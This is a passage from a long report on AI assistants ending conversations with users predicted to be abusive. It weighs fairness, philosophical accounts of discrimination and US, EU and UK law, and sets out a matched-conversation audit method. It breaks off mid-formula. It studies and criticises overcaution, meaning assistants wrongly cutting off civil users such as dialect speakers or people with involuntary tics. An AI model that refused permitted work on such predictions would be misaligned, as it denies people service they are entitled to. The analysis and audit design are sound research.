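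When a company acts on scores, calibration affects how it treats people as well as what it believes about them. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of abuse in Group X but only 60% in Group Y. If the company cut off everyone who scored 0.8, it would be wrong 20% of the time in Group X and 40% of the time in Group Y. Long points out that this amounts to setting a lower threshold for Group Y.

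Precision is more useful to a moderator reviewing an appeal, who needs to know how much to trust a flag. Comparing flag rates requires no judgment about who was abusive, so it is a reasonable first check when the labels are doubtful. The two individual measures suit complaints about a particular decision, such as when a user asks whether the system would have continued the conversation if the same request had been in another dialect.

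Different thresholds can sometimes be fair for a reason unrelated to base rates. Long accepts them when mistakes harm one group more. If someone relies on the assistant to write because of a disability, wrongly closing their conversation might do nine times as much harm as rightly closing one prevents, instead of four times. The cost rule would then raise the threshold from 80% to 90%.

A company can also reduce the conflict by making fewer mistakes. If precision in the example rose from 60% to 95% in both groups, with the same share of abuse caught, the number of civil users wrongly flagged would fall from 160 to about 13 in Group X and from 320 to about 25 in Group Y. The rate of wrongful flags would still be twice as high in Group Y, but far fewer people would lose service. Waiting until a user has been abusive is probably the easiest way to approach that precision, although the assistant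 could still mistake dialect for abuse.

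## Whether an accurate group prediction can still be unfair

Equal error rates would not console a civil user who lost service because of what other people did. That user could accept that the company's figures about those people were correct and still call the decision unfair. The published policies described so far respond to conduct, so the complaint is mainly about a system that a company could build. It goes like this:

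1. Being cut off burdens the user.
2. This user has not been abusive.
3. The case against the user rests mainly on facts about other people.
4. It is unfair to burden someone on such grounds when evidence about that person is cheaply available.

So it is unfair to cut the user off because of a forecast.

The argument also assumes that such evidence is easy to get, as it usually is in a chat. "Unfair" here means there is a serious moral reason against the decision, though a grave enough danger might outweigh it.

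### What the user loses

Claude's users can start a new conversation within seconds of losing one, so the burden may look too small to matter.

Small burdens matter more when they keep falling on the same people. Suppose an assistant wrongly closes 1% of civil conversations, and everyone has 1,000 civil conversations a year. If the mistakes are random, each user loses about 10 conversations. If they all affect speakers of one dialect, who are a tenth of users, each speaker loses about 100, or two a week. The burden is also greater for people who depend on the service, such as someone who needs an assistant to write because of a disability.

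A user might end up better off by moving to a better assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* discusses a woman who finds a better-paid job after her employer fires her for being a woman. She gains overall, but she still loses the job she had. A user cut off halfway through a piece of work also loses something, whatever happens afterward.

However, a polite warning does the user almost no harm, so the argument is weak against warnings and much stronger against hard disengagement, long blocks and bans.

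### Acting before any abuse

When an AI system disengages from a user it predicts will be abusive, it singles out someone who has not been abusive yet. That user may reasonably object, even though prevention always comes before the act. Banks also lock their vaults before anyone robs them, but they lock everybody out, so they aren't accusing anyone.

Car insurance is a closer comparison, because insurers charge teenagers more before they have had an accident. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer uses insurance as a model of deciding by generalization and says that most people accept it. People who have done nothing wrong may therefore have to bear some burdens, but they shouldn't be punished. A company that bans someone for "abusive behavior" based on a prediction is punishing them for something they haven't done.

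Abuse is also a choice, unlike most car accidents. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote David Wasserman's objection that such predictions ignore a person's capacity to act differently from their associates or their own past. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, sets a similar condition that predictions about people's choices should leave room for them to choose. If the system warns a user instead of closing the conversation, the user can still choose not to be abusive.

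### Relying on facts about other people

Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends generalizations that are truer of a group than of everyone else, even though they are not true of every member. Teenagers, for instance, are relatively bad drivers. Schauer also doubts that any other kind of evidence exists, and concludes that what looks like individualized analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie", which suggests that the two are a couple, but only because people who talk that way usually are.

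Likewise, an insult like "You're useless" is evidence of hostility only because most people who write it are angry with whoever they are addressing. If it were always unfair to rely on facts about other people, an assistant could not fairly disengage even after ten insults.

But people do distinguish between kinds of evidence, as a well-known legal puzzle shows. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* traces it to a 1977 book by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In the version in *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, 1,000 people watch a football match for which the organizers sold only 100 tickets. Someone sues a spectator called Hatter for getting in without paying, and these numbers are the only evidence. There is a 90% chance that Hatter didn't pay, but holding Hatter liable seems wrong. Yet courts accept eyewitnesses who are less than 90% reliable.

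In Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road. She can't see its color, but six in ten taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab. A civil court requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people hesitate to make Red Cab pay. Thomson suspects they hesitate because they want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the claim. This connection can take three forms, and the last column of the table applies each one to AI assistants.

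| Causal connection | Taxi example | Chat example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, if true, explains the evidence | The taxi looked red to a witness because it was red | The user wrote an insult because they were hostile |
| The evidence explains what happened | A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers led to the accident | A third wrong answer makes the user lose their temper |
| One cause explains both | A drunk driver caused this accident and hit a parked car four blocks later | A bad mood explains curt messages now and an insult later |

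A user's dialect normally has none of these connections to abuse, but signs that a conversation is going wrong often have at least one, even when nobody has been abusive yet.

The causal connection does not have to make the evidence stronger. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, and compares the problem to a lottery. Alfred knows only that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets, and concludes that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know that he would, and wouldn't have known even if there were a million tickets. In the same way, a jury that relies on numbers alone is right only by luck. Thomson is sympathetic to the view that this makes the verdict unjust.

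This view is compatible with Schauer's observation. Thomson is willing to grant that all evidence may ultimately be statistical, since people need statistics to judge whether a causal explanation is likely. Statistics can also point to a cause directly, as when the racial makeup of a workforce suggests that the employer intends to discriminate. The figures need to support an explanation of the particular case.

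*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to causal accounts like this one. It also objects that such accounts implausibly imply that anyone who convicts an innocent person is at fault. Thomson could reply that a jury only has to be sure enough that its evidence guarantees guilt, and even a careful jury can be sure of something false.

*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) agrees with Schauer that all evidence relies on generalizations, but argues that fitting a profile is no evidence of guilt. That claim is easier to accept for guilt than for forecasts. If 5% of one group's conversations become abusive and 1% of another's do, knowing a user's group helps a company predict abuse, even if it reveals nothing about what the user has done. Schauer also seems to treat guilt as special. Sugden points out in *246 kinds of cheese, but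 just one way to eat it* that Schauer accepts statistical evidence in civil cases but not in criminal ones, although the argument seems to apply equally to both.

The claim about other people should therefore be narrowed to say that the case against the user rests mainly on facts with no causal connection to that user's own hostility. This narrower claim is usually true when a system disengages because someone resembles abusive users, but often false when the system responds to signs in the conversation.

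A forecast may be unfair even when the trait it relies on is a cause of the abuse. If an assistant keeps misunderstanding a dialect, for example, people who speak it may lose their tempers more often, and their dialect would then be one cause of the abuse. It would be perverse to cut them off early for anger that the assistant's own mistakes would provoke.

### The cost of waiting

Schauer's practical defense of generalization is that nobody can investigate every individual before every decision. This argument is persuasive when applied to an insurer, which can't watch each applicant drive for a year, but much weaker when applied to an AI assistant, which can get more evidence by replying to the user.

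Waiting does have drawbacks, including possible harm to the model if it has interests. Thomson's reasoning is similar to the cost rule: the more the loss from acting on a false belief exceeds the loss from failing to act on a true one, the surer one should be before acting. Waiting usually exposes an assistant to only one insult. With the invented base rate used earlier and the error rates of the best forecasting model, acting early would cut off about 90 civil users for every abusive one. Someone would have to consider one insult to a model very serious to think that worthwhile.

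Evidence can also be easy for the company to get but burdensome for the user. A company could demand identification or search through a year of old chats, but many users would rather risk losing a conversation. Letting the user send another message is a way to gather evidence without burdening them.

The argument requires the company to look at the individual but lets it consider the group as well. Munch and Knudsen quote the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defines treating someone as an individual as using all relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". A system could meet this definition by reading everything the user wrote and also taking a group average into account. Eidelson objects elsewhere that the definition turns a specific complaint about how people treat each other into a general duty to be careful with evidence.

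### Moral stakes and standards of evidence

Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger, think that moral stakes also affect what people may believe. On this view, called moral encroachment, a belief may need more evidence if a mistake would wrong somebody. Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. Moss argues that people should often keep in mind that an individual could be an exception to the statistics. Bolinger is concerned with people who treat a generalization as settled when deciding what to do, because the resulting mistakes fall repeatedly on the same group.

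Thomson makes a similar point about claims to knowledge. If I put cold chicken in the icebox this morning, I can say I know it is there as long as a mistake would at worst mean a wasted trip to the kitchen for you. If a mistake would be terrible for you, I should get up and look first.

Critics reply that stakes should affect people's actions but not their beliefs, which should depend only on evidence. Georgi Gardiner, for example, argues that the beliefs that seem to require moral encroachment often rest on an ordinary mistake, such as neglecting some of the evidence.

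This dispute may make little practical difference for a system that produces a score. The rule for choosing a response already requires a higher probability for a harsher response, without changing the estimate. The dispute matters more if the company converts the score into a label such as "abusive user", which other systems then treat as a fact. On Bolinger's view, the company would need better evidence to rely on that label than to record the score.

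Moral encroachment also might not rule out judging people by their group. If high stakes only raise the probability needed to justify a judgment, a strong enough group statistic would still justify one. Thomson holds that no probability is high enough by itself, which the lottery example is meant to show.

### What makes discrimination wrong

It seems worse to cut someone off because of a prediction based on their race or disability than because of one based on their punctuation, even if both predictions are equally accurate, but philosophers disagree about why.

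Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because it harms people, especially those who are already badly off. One difficulty for this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that many small acts can add up to a serious disadvantage for a group, while each person's contribution may be too small to make any difference. That is less of a problem here, because a single company's rule could apply to millions of conversations.

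Discrimination that harms nobody is a harder case. Suppose the employer who fired the woman for being a woman hides the reason and she never suspects it, she finds a better job, and other women are no worse off. Many people would still call the firing wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the firing shows the employer's bad character without being wrong in itself. This reply is hard to apply to software, because software has no character to criticize, although its designers do.

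Eidelson argues that discrimination can be wrong because it disrespects people as individuals. People partly shape their own lives through their choices, so respecting them requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of those choices. It does not require ignoring their group, and taking account of race can even be necessary, for example when racial bias has distorted the evidence about someone. By the same reasoning, a company might need to allow for a user's dialect when it interprets a toxicity score.

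Munch and Knudsen object that autonomy and individuality are distinct, since locking someone up violates their autonomy but doesn't obviously deny that they are an individual. They propose that treating someone as an individual means recognizing them as an agent, whose actions come from their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

Hellman (2008), in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. An act demeans people if, given history and social convention, it expresses that they are of lesser worth, and if whoever does it has power over them. An act can be demeaning without bad intentions or hurt feelings. Critics think that social meaning matters only because of harm or bad attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who innocently uses a foreign slur. If this harms nobody, it is unclear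 why it would be wrong. A secret hostility score raises a similar doubt, because it is hard to say what a decision expresses if nobody outside the company can tell why it was made.

In the later *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman points out that past injustice can create real differences between people, so acting on accurate data makes the injustice worse, and more accurate data would not help. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman regards this as a reason against acting on the data, but one that other considerations can outweigh. If an assistant angers dialect speakers by misunderstanding them, and that poor service is itself unjust, this argument would explain what is wrong with cutting them off.

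Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do so in several ways. It can lower a group's standing in society, or deny people something they need to participate in society fully and equally. It can also deny them "deliberative freedom", the freedom to make decisions without constantly treating a trait such as race as a drawback. A user who rewrites every message in standard English for fear that the AI will end the conversation lacks this freedom. Sangiovanni replies in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that the loss of deliberative freedom is not a separate objection to discrimination. One reason to agree is that people usually have to keep a trait constantly in mind only if society already treats their group as inferior.

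### Identical messages in two dialects

Suppose two users ask for help with a spreadsheet in equally friendly messages that differ only in dialect, and the system ends its conversation with one of them. Suppose also that speakers of that user's dialect really are abusive slightly more often.

If the dialect is African American English, Hellman could object that the decision repeats a demeaning stereotype of Black people as hostile. Moreau could add that speakers would have to watch how they write, and Lippert-Rasmussen could add that the decision worsens a disadvantage they already face. These objections would be much weaker for a regional dialect whose speakers have not suffered similar treatment.

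On Eidelson's account, whether the decision was disrespectful depends on how the system reached it. Ignoring the user's friendly wording would be disrespectful, because the user chose it. But if the system gave that wording its full weight and the dialect only tipped a close decision, using the dialect would not be disrespectful in itself. Eidelson could still object that closing the conversation left the user no chance to behave well.

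### A user once banned for abuse

Suppose a company lifted a user's ban six months ago and the user has been polite ever since. Eidelson describes a similar case, in which someone rejects a job applicant because of a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The company can consider the user's earlier abuse, because it was a choice, but it should also consider the six polite months. The objection to judging the user by the earlier abuse alone is much weaker on the day the ban ends, because there is no later behavior to consider.

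Past fault doesn't justify blaming someone for something else. Thomson imagines two men, Tice and Simonson, who independently shoot at a third man, intending to kill him. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet causes the death. Tice is guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson is uncomfortable convicting him of murder on the 95% chance that the fatal pellet was his. Likewise, a user who was abusive last year deserves blame for that abuse, but not for an insult they haven't written.

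Hellman, Moreau and Lippert-Rasmussen would have less to object to here, since society doesn't usually treat formerly banned users as inferior. They would have more to object to if the original ban resulted from a misread dialect, because the company would then be using one injustice to justify another.

### Involuntary swearing

Suppose a user with Tourette syndrome asks a voice assistant to set a timer, and the transcript includes an involuntary obscenity. People who swear at assistants may be more likely to be abusive. The system may even treat the obscenity as abuse that has already happened, rather than as a predictor of abuse.

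On Munch and Knudsen's account, the obscenity is not the user's action in the relevant sense, because the user did not intend it. On Thomson's account, it is not good evidence of hostility, because the tic caused it rather than hostility. Eidelson could object that the system treats something involuntary as a sign of the user's character.

The other accounts support the user too. The user belongs to a group that is often badly off, and may have no convenient alternative to speech. They might also have to think about their tics whenever they needed the assistant, which Moreau would count as a loss of deliberative freedom. Hellman's objection is strongest if the company knew about the problem and kept the rule, because keeping it could express the view that disabled users matter less. If the company never considered disabled users, it may still have been negligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia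 of Philosophy reports that Moreau regards this kind of negligence as a failure to treat other people's interests as equally important.

### Objections to each ground for disengaging

Lippert-Rasmussen, Hellman and Moreau give different reasons, but all three pay close attention to a group's place in society. Eidelson is more concerned with whether the company took the individual's choices seriously. These writers would therefore object to the four grounds in different circumstances.

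| Ground | When Eidelson could object | When the other three could object |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The user did not choose the behavior | The system mainly misreads a disadvantaged group |
| Trajectory | The user gets no chance to change course | The warning signs include that group's normal way of writing |
| Record | The system ignores how the user has behaved since | The record includes earlier mistakes about that group |
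| Resemblance | The system ignores the user's own choices | The shared trait marks membership in that group |

Disengaging is least open to objection when the user chose to be abusive and the system understood the abuse correctly. Disengaging because a user resembles abusive users is the most open to objection, though the reasons vary by case.

Suppose a system cuts off new users who write in lowercase and ask about a certain video game, because banned users often did the same. These users aren't a disadvantaged group, and philosophers dispute whether treating them this way is discrimination, just as they dispute whether a restaurant that turns away Scorpios discriminates. Eidelson could still object if the system ignored everything else the user wrote. Anyone who accepts the argument from easily obtained evidence could also object, because that argument doesn't depend on which trait the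 users share.

The disagreement reverses if a system carefully reads the whole conversation and then also factors in an accurate average rate of abuse for the user's race. The system has considered the user's choices, so Eidelson's objection to ignoring them no longer applies. Hellman and Moreau could still object to what the decision expresses, or to the position it puts members of that race in. Making the average more accurate would not answer either objection.

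## What discrimination law says about refusing service on a prediction

Courts have often ruled on whether someone may act on an accurate average about a group, in cases about pensions, apartments and electricity meters. None of the rulings discussed here involves an AI assistant, so applying them to one is partly guesswork.

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which Americans call disparate treatment and disparate impact. A company discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. It discriminates indirectly if a rule that doesn't mention the trait puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify the rule. A company would discriminate directly if its assistant factored the average hostility score for a user's race into that user's score. It might discriminate indirectly if its assistant flagged everyone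 who swore and one group swore more without being more abusive.

### True averages in court

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this was true of women on average but ruled against the department, because many of those women would die sooner than the average man. It held that even "a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person whom the generalization doesn't fit.

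*Manhart* is an employment case and gives customers no rights. It also involved an employer that openly sorted people by sex, which a text classifier may never do. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, thought an employer should be free to use reliable statistics when it can't assess individuals, as when it can't know how long each worker will live. But he accepted that an employer couldn't refuse women heavy labor because of an average, since an individual woman could prove the average wrong. A user can prove a prediction wrong in much the same way by sending a polite message, so even the dissent offers little support for cutting people off because of a prediction.

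California courts have applied the *Manhart* principle to customers. In the California Supreme Court's *Marina Point, Ltd. v. Wolfson* (1982), a landlord with 846 apartments had stopped renting to families with children and refused to renew the lease of a couple with a small son. The trial court found that children are "rowdier, noisier, more mischievous and more boisterous than adults". The manager described arson and batting practice in the hallways, but didn't say what share of the children misbehaved this way or whether the landlord had first tried ordinary rules. Two neighbors testified that the couple's son hadn't bothered them.

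The landlord lost under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that guarantees equal access to businesses. The California Supreme Court held that a business may remove people who disrupt it, but may not exclude a whole class on "a generalized prediction" that its members are more likely to misbehave. The majority reasoned that otherwise businesses could turn away sailors or motorcyclists. The court's distinction is very close to the one between disengaging because of a user's conduct and disengaging because the user resembles people who have been abusive. The dissent argued that older tenants should be able to choose a quiet place to live, but that concern doesn't apply to a private chat, where a user's behavior doesn't disturb other users.

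Courts have since limited the Act to personal characteristics similar to those it lists, which include race, sex, disability and primary language. Courts treat age as similar enough, although it isn't listed. In *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018), a California Court of Appeal case, the dating app allegedly charged users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for a premium service that cost younger users $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder argued that younger people have less money. The court replied that some older users are poorer than some younger ones, and allowed the lawsuit to continue. If charging some users more can violate the Act, giving them worse service probably can too. A company might therefore still violate it by giving distrusted users less detailed answers instead of closing their chats.

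### Intent in California

Unless a claim under the Unruh Act rests on a violation of federal disability law, the plaintiff must show that the business discriminated intentionally. Showing that a neutral policy hurts one group more than others isn't enough.

In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2023, a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook's advertising tools kept insurance ads from women and older people. The trial court had dismissed the case because it thought the tools were neutral. The appeals court disagreed because an algorithm isn't neutral if it relies on users' age and gender to decide who sees an ad. A legitimate business purpose, such as showing people relevant ads, did not excuse this. The court added that unequal effects can be evidence of intent, though they aren't enough on their own.

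The court had to assume that the allegations were true, so it decided only that the case could go ahead. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents the plaintiff, announced in *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook’s Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* that the California Supreme Court had then declined to review the decision.

An assistant that used race or sex as an input to a hostility score would closely resemble Facebook's alleged system. A classifier that misread African American English without using race would be much harder to challenge, because the user would have to show that the company meant to treat Black users worse. A court might infer intent if the company had measured the problem and chosen not to fix it, but courts have required "willful, affirmative misconduct", which is hard to prove.

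The closest case to a user losing access to an AI assistant is *Young v. Facebook, Inc.* (2011), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Karen Beth Young, who has bipolar disorder, used Facebook to meet people interested in cancer-related causes. Facebook's security system flagged her account because she was sending friend requests too quickly or too many people were ignoring them. Facebook disabled the account, agreed to restore it, and then disabled it permanently. Young drove from Maryland to the company's headquarters in California, where a receptionist told her nobody would meet or speak with her.

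The judge expressed sympathy but dismissed the case. Young had not alleged that Facebook treated her differently because of her disability. Her complaint was essentially that it treated all users "in the same cold, automated way". The contract claim also failed, because Facebook's terms allowed it to close accounts. However, the judge thought that closing an account arbitrarily or in bad faith could conceivably breach the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. Facebook had reacted to something Young did, so the case doesn't settle how the law applies when a company acts on a prediction.

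A company might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* a federal court in California applied this immunity to X's suspension of a user's account, even though X had allegedly used AI to select the account. In *Liapes*, the California Court of Appeal rejected the same defense because Facebook had allegedly helped create the discrimination. An assistant writes its own replies, so its maker may find it harder to argue that refusing to reply is a decision about publishing someone else's content.

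### Federal law and online services

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably doesn't cover AI assistants. The text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Title II Of The Civil Rights Act (Public Accommodations)*, bars discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants, theaters and stadiums. It doesn't mention sex or disability. In *Hall v. Twitter, Inc* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held that a company offering only online services is not a place of public accommodation under Title II, and cited several courts that had reached the same conclusion.

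Section 1981, another civil rights law, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. It isn't limited to physical places, so it fits a subscription to an assistant better than Title II does. But it covers only intentional discrimination, and in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different if not for race.

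The plaintiff in *Hall* failed on this point. Twitter had suspended Daniel Hall for abusive tweets, and he argued that the suspension discriminated against white people because most conservatives are white. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire replied that, at best, he had described discrimination against a political view. A correlation between dialect and race would probably also not be enough by itself. But if a company screened for a dialect in order to exclude Black users, race would be its reason.

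Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids businesses that count as public accommodations from using eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people, unless those criteria are necessary. It also requires these businesses to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled people. A business could comply by having its voice assistant ignore obscenities that a user with Tourette syndrome says involuntarily.

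Judges disagree about whether Title III applies to a business that exists only online. Illinois Lawyer Now's *District Court in Minnesota Makes the Case* (2025) describes a Minnesota decision that favors including websites, and a split among federal appeals courts in which the First and Seventh Circuits read the law more broadly while the Third, Sixth and Ninth require a physical place. Disability World's *Title III and the web* (2026) classifies the Third Circuit differently but agrees that the Ninth takes a narrow view. The Ninth Circuit's view matters because the court covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based. The Justice Department could clarify whether Title III covers websites by issuing a rule, but it had not proposed one as of mid-2026.

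Whether the ADA covers the assistant also affects what a Californian could win. Title III gives private plaintiffs no damages, as Disability World notes, but the California Supreme Court held in *Munson v. Del Taco* (2009) that anyone who proves an ADA violation can get damages under state law without proving intent. If the ADA doesn't cover the assistant, the user has to prove intentional discrimination.

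### Disparate impact since 2025

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the theory later spread to fair housing and equal credit.

On April 23, 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant laws and to reassess pending cases. The order also tells the attorney general to repeal or amend disparate-impact rules for programs that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed such provisions from its own regulations in December 2025. *Trump's Executive Order*, by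 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which opposes the order, adds that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions.

A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so people can still sue where Congress or a state allows it. The order changes little for users of AI assistants anyway, because section 1981 and most Unruh Act claims already required proof of intent.

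State and local laws may offer more protection. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Freedom Watch vs. Google*, the District of Columbia forbids unintentional discrimination through disparate impact, and the D.C. Council overturned a court ruling that limited the District's public accommodations law to businesses with a physical location. A speaker of African American English whose messages a classifier kept mislabeling might therefore have a better claim in Washington than in San Francisco. The executive order could eventually threaten such laws, since it calls for the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

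### Equality law in Europe

The European Union's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, requires member states to prohibit both direct and indirect discrimination in services available to the public, including services without a physical location. A neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Users don't have to prove that the company intended to discriminate. The directive doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, so a company that penalized network addresses from one country would not automatically violate it. A 2004 directive covers sex discrimination in services, but disabled users mostly depend on national law for protection.

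The ruling most relevant to predictions is *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa installed its meters at least six meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, because some residents had tampered with meters. Elsewhere they were at about eye level. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she couldn't read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could claim discrimination even if she was not Roma, because the measure affected her too.

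The judges left the final decision to a Bulgarian court but gave it strong hints. If the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnicity, including stereotypes, the discrimination was direct. Otherwise it was probably still indirect discrimination, which the company would struggle to justify, partly because the practice stigmatized residents who had never tampered with a meter. A company would face similar questions if it treated everyone on a shared network as suspicious because some had been abusive, and most of the network's users belonged to one ethnic group.

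In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. The result resembles *Manhart*, but the case is weaker support for a general rule against using true averages, because the Court objected mainly that EU lawmakers had made equal premiums their goal and then allowed an exception with no time limit.

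In 2004, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a case brought by the European Roma Rights Centre. British immigration officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma travelers more skeptically than others because Roma were more likely to seek asylum. The court held that this was direct discrimination. Lady Hale, one of the judges, explained that people are entitled to be treated as individuals, even if an assumption about their group is true of most of its members.

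Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public. It also protects disabled people from unfavorable treatment because of something that results from their disability, such as involuntary swearing caused by Tourette syndrome, unless the provider can justify the treatment or could not reasonably have known about the disability. Service providers must also plan reasonable adjustments for disabled people in advance, so a company shouldn't wait for a disabled user to complain.

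### Rights to an explanation or a human review

Two other EU laws regulate how a company makes such decisions, whichever group the user belongs to. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions in some circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, but it usually has to let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

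In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. A firm that sold hostility scores to chatbot companies could be in the same position. It is harder to say whether losing an assistant is significant enough for the EU's rule on automated decisions to apply. One closed chat almost certainly isn't, but a permanent ban might be for someone who needs the assistant for their job. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The UK has already loosened its own version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

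The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they suspend an account because of something the user provided. Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, must handle complaints and may not let software alone decide them. A private chat doesn't spread anything to the public, so the rule on complaints probably doesn't cover it. Saving conversations might make an assistant a hosting service, though this is unsettled. Even then, a company that suspended someone for messages it expected them to write could argue that it only has to give reasons when it suspends people for messages they have already written.

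### Four systems under these laws

The table shows how the equality laws would probably apply to four invented systems. Every entry is a prediction about untested claims.

| System | US federal law | California's Unruh Act | EU and British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an average for the user's race to the score | Good claim under section 1981 | Good claim | Direct discrimination |
| Misreads a dialect without using race | Weak claim without proof of intent | Weak claim without proof of intent | Indirect discrimination, unless the company can justify it |
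| Cuts off users for involuntary swearing | Depends on whether the ADA covers online services | Needs an ADA violation or proof of intent | Good claim in Britain if the company should have known; varies within the EU |
| Shuts out new users who write in lowercase and ask about a certain game | No claim | No claim, since neither is a protected characteristic | No claim |

The second system is the most plausible given current research, and it is the one American law handles worst. In Europe, the burden of proof would shift to the company once a user established facts suggesting discrimination. But the user would first need some evidence that the assistant treated speakers of other dialects better, and a single closed conversation doesn't provide any.

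## How to audit disengagement for group exclusion

A user whose conversation ends early can't tell whether the assistant would have carried on with someone else. Finding out requires comparing many conversations. Outsiders can do this by posing as users, which lets them test whether a change of dialect changes the assistant's response. The company that operates the assistant can use its own records, and only it can learn how many real users its system wrongly cuts off. The example figures for assistants below are invented, except those from Guey and colleagues.

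### Matched conversations

In a matched-conversation test, an auditor sends requests that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2016) ran a similar test on Airbnb by sending hosts identical requests under different names. Hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than guests with distinctively white ones. The gap persisted among both Black and white hosts and for both cheap and expensive properties.

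An outsider could audit an assistant as follows:

1. Write at least 100 scripts of about five user messages each, all with a harmless task such as fixing a spreadsheet.
2. Prepare a civil version of each script, a version in which the user is frustrated with the task, and a version in which the user abuses the assistant.
3. Rewrite each version so that it differs in one sign of group membership, such as dialect, a name or a mention of a disability.
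4. Ask native speakers of the dialect, or members of the group, whether the wording is natural and whether the matched versions are equally polite or rude.
5. Choose the main outcome and the main comparison, and publish both before the first run.
6. Run every version many times in random order over the same days, each time in a new conversation.
7. Record separately whether the assistant ended the conversation, paused, set a boundary, offered further help or did the work.

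If disengagement rates differ between groups in the civil versions, the assistant is wrongly disengaging from one group more often. A gap in the abusive versions means that it penalizes the same misconduct differently depending on the group. An auditor needs to test both, because an assistant could treat abusive users from every group the same and still mistake one group's ordinary messages for abuse. The frustrated versions are probably the most realistic test for this error, since they contain bluntness and swearing that a classifier is likely to misclassify as abuse.

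Dialect is the hardest sign to vary. *Dialect vs Demographics* acknowledges that recruiting native speakers would be the gold standard, but the researchers worried that free writing would change the difficulty of the prompts. Their instruction in African American English asks the model to "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a mistake a native speaker would have caught. An auditor could ask native speakers to write both versions of each script, ask other speakers to rate how hostile each version sounds, and discard any pair whose ratings differ.

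It also helps to include two mainstream wordings of the same script. If the assistant treats them as differently as it treats the two dialects, the gap between the dialects may come from ordinary differences in phrasing.

Auditors should hide the user's apparent group from the people or models that classify the replies. In a dialect test, the user's message reveals the group, so auditors should show them only the assistant's reply. The reply still reveals the group if the assistant copies the user's dialect.

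Guey and colleagues did not test the app that people use, but auditors should where possible. In the app, they can check whether the thread still accepts messages. However, a company might ban an account that sends thousands of scripted insults, even if the company's rules exempt research. If the auditor asks permission first, the company could give those accounts special treatment.

### Sample sizes

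Wrongful disengagement is probably rare, so a small test will usually miss a difference between groups. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

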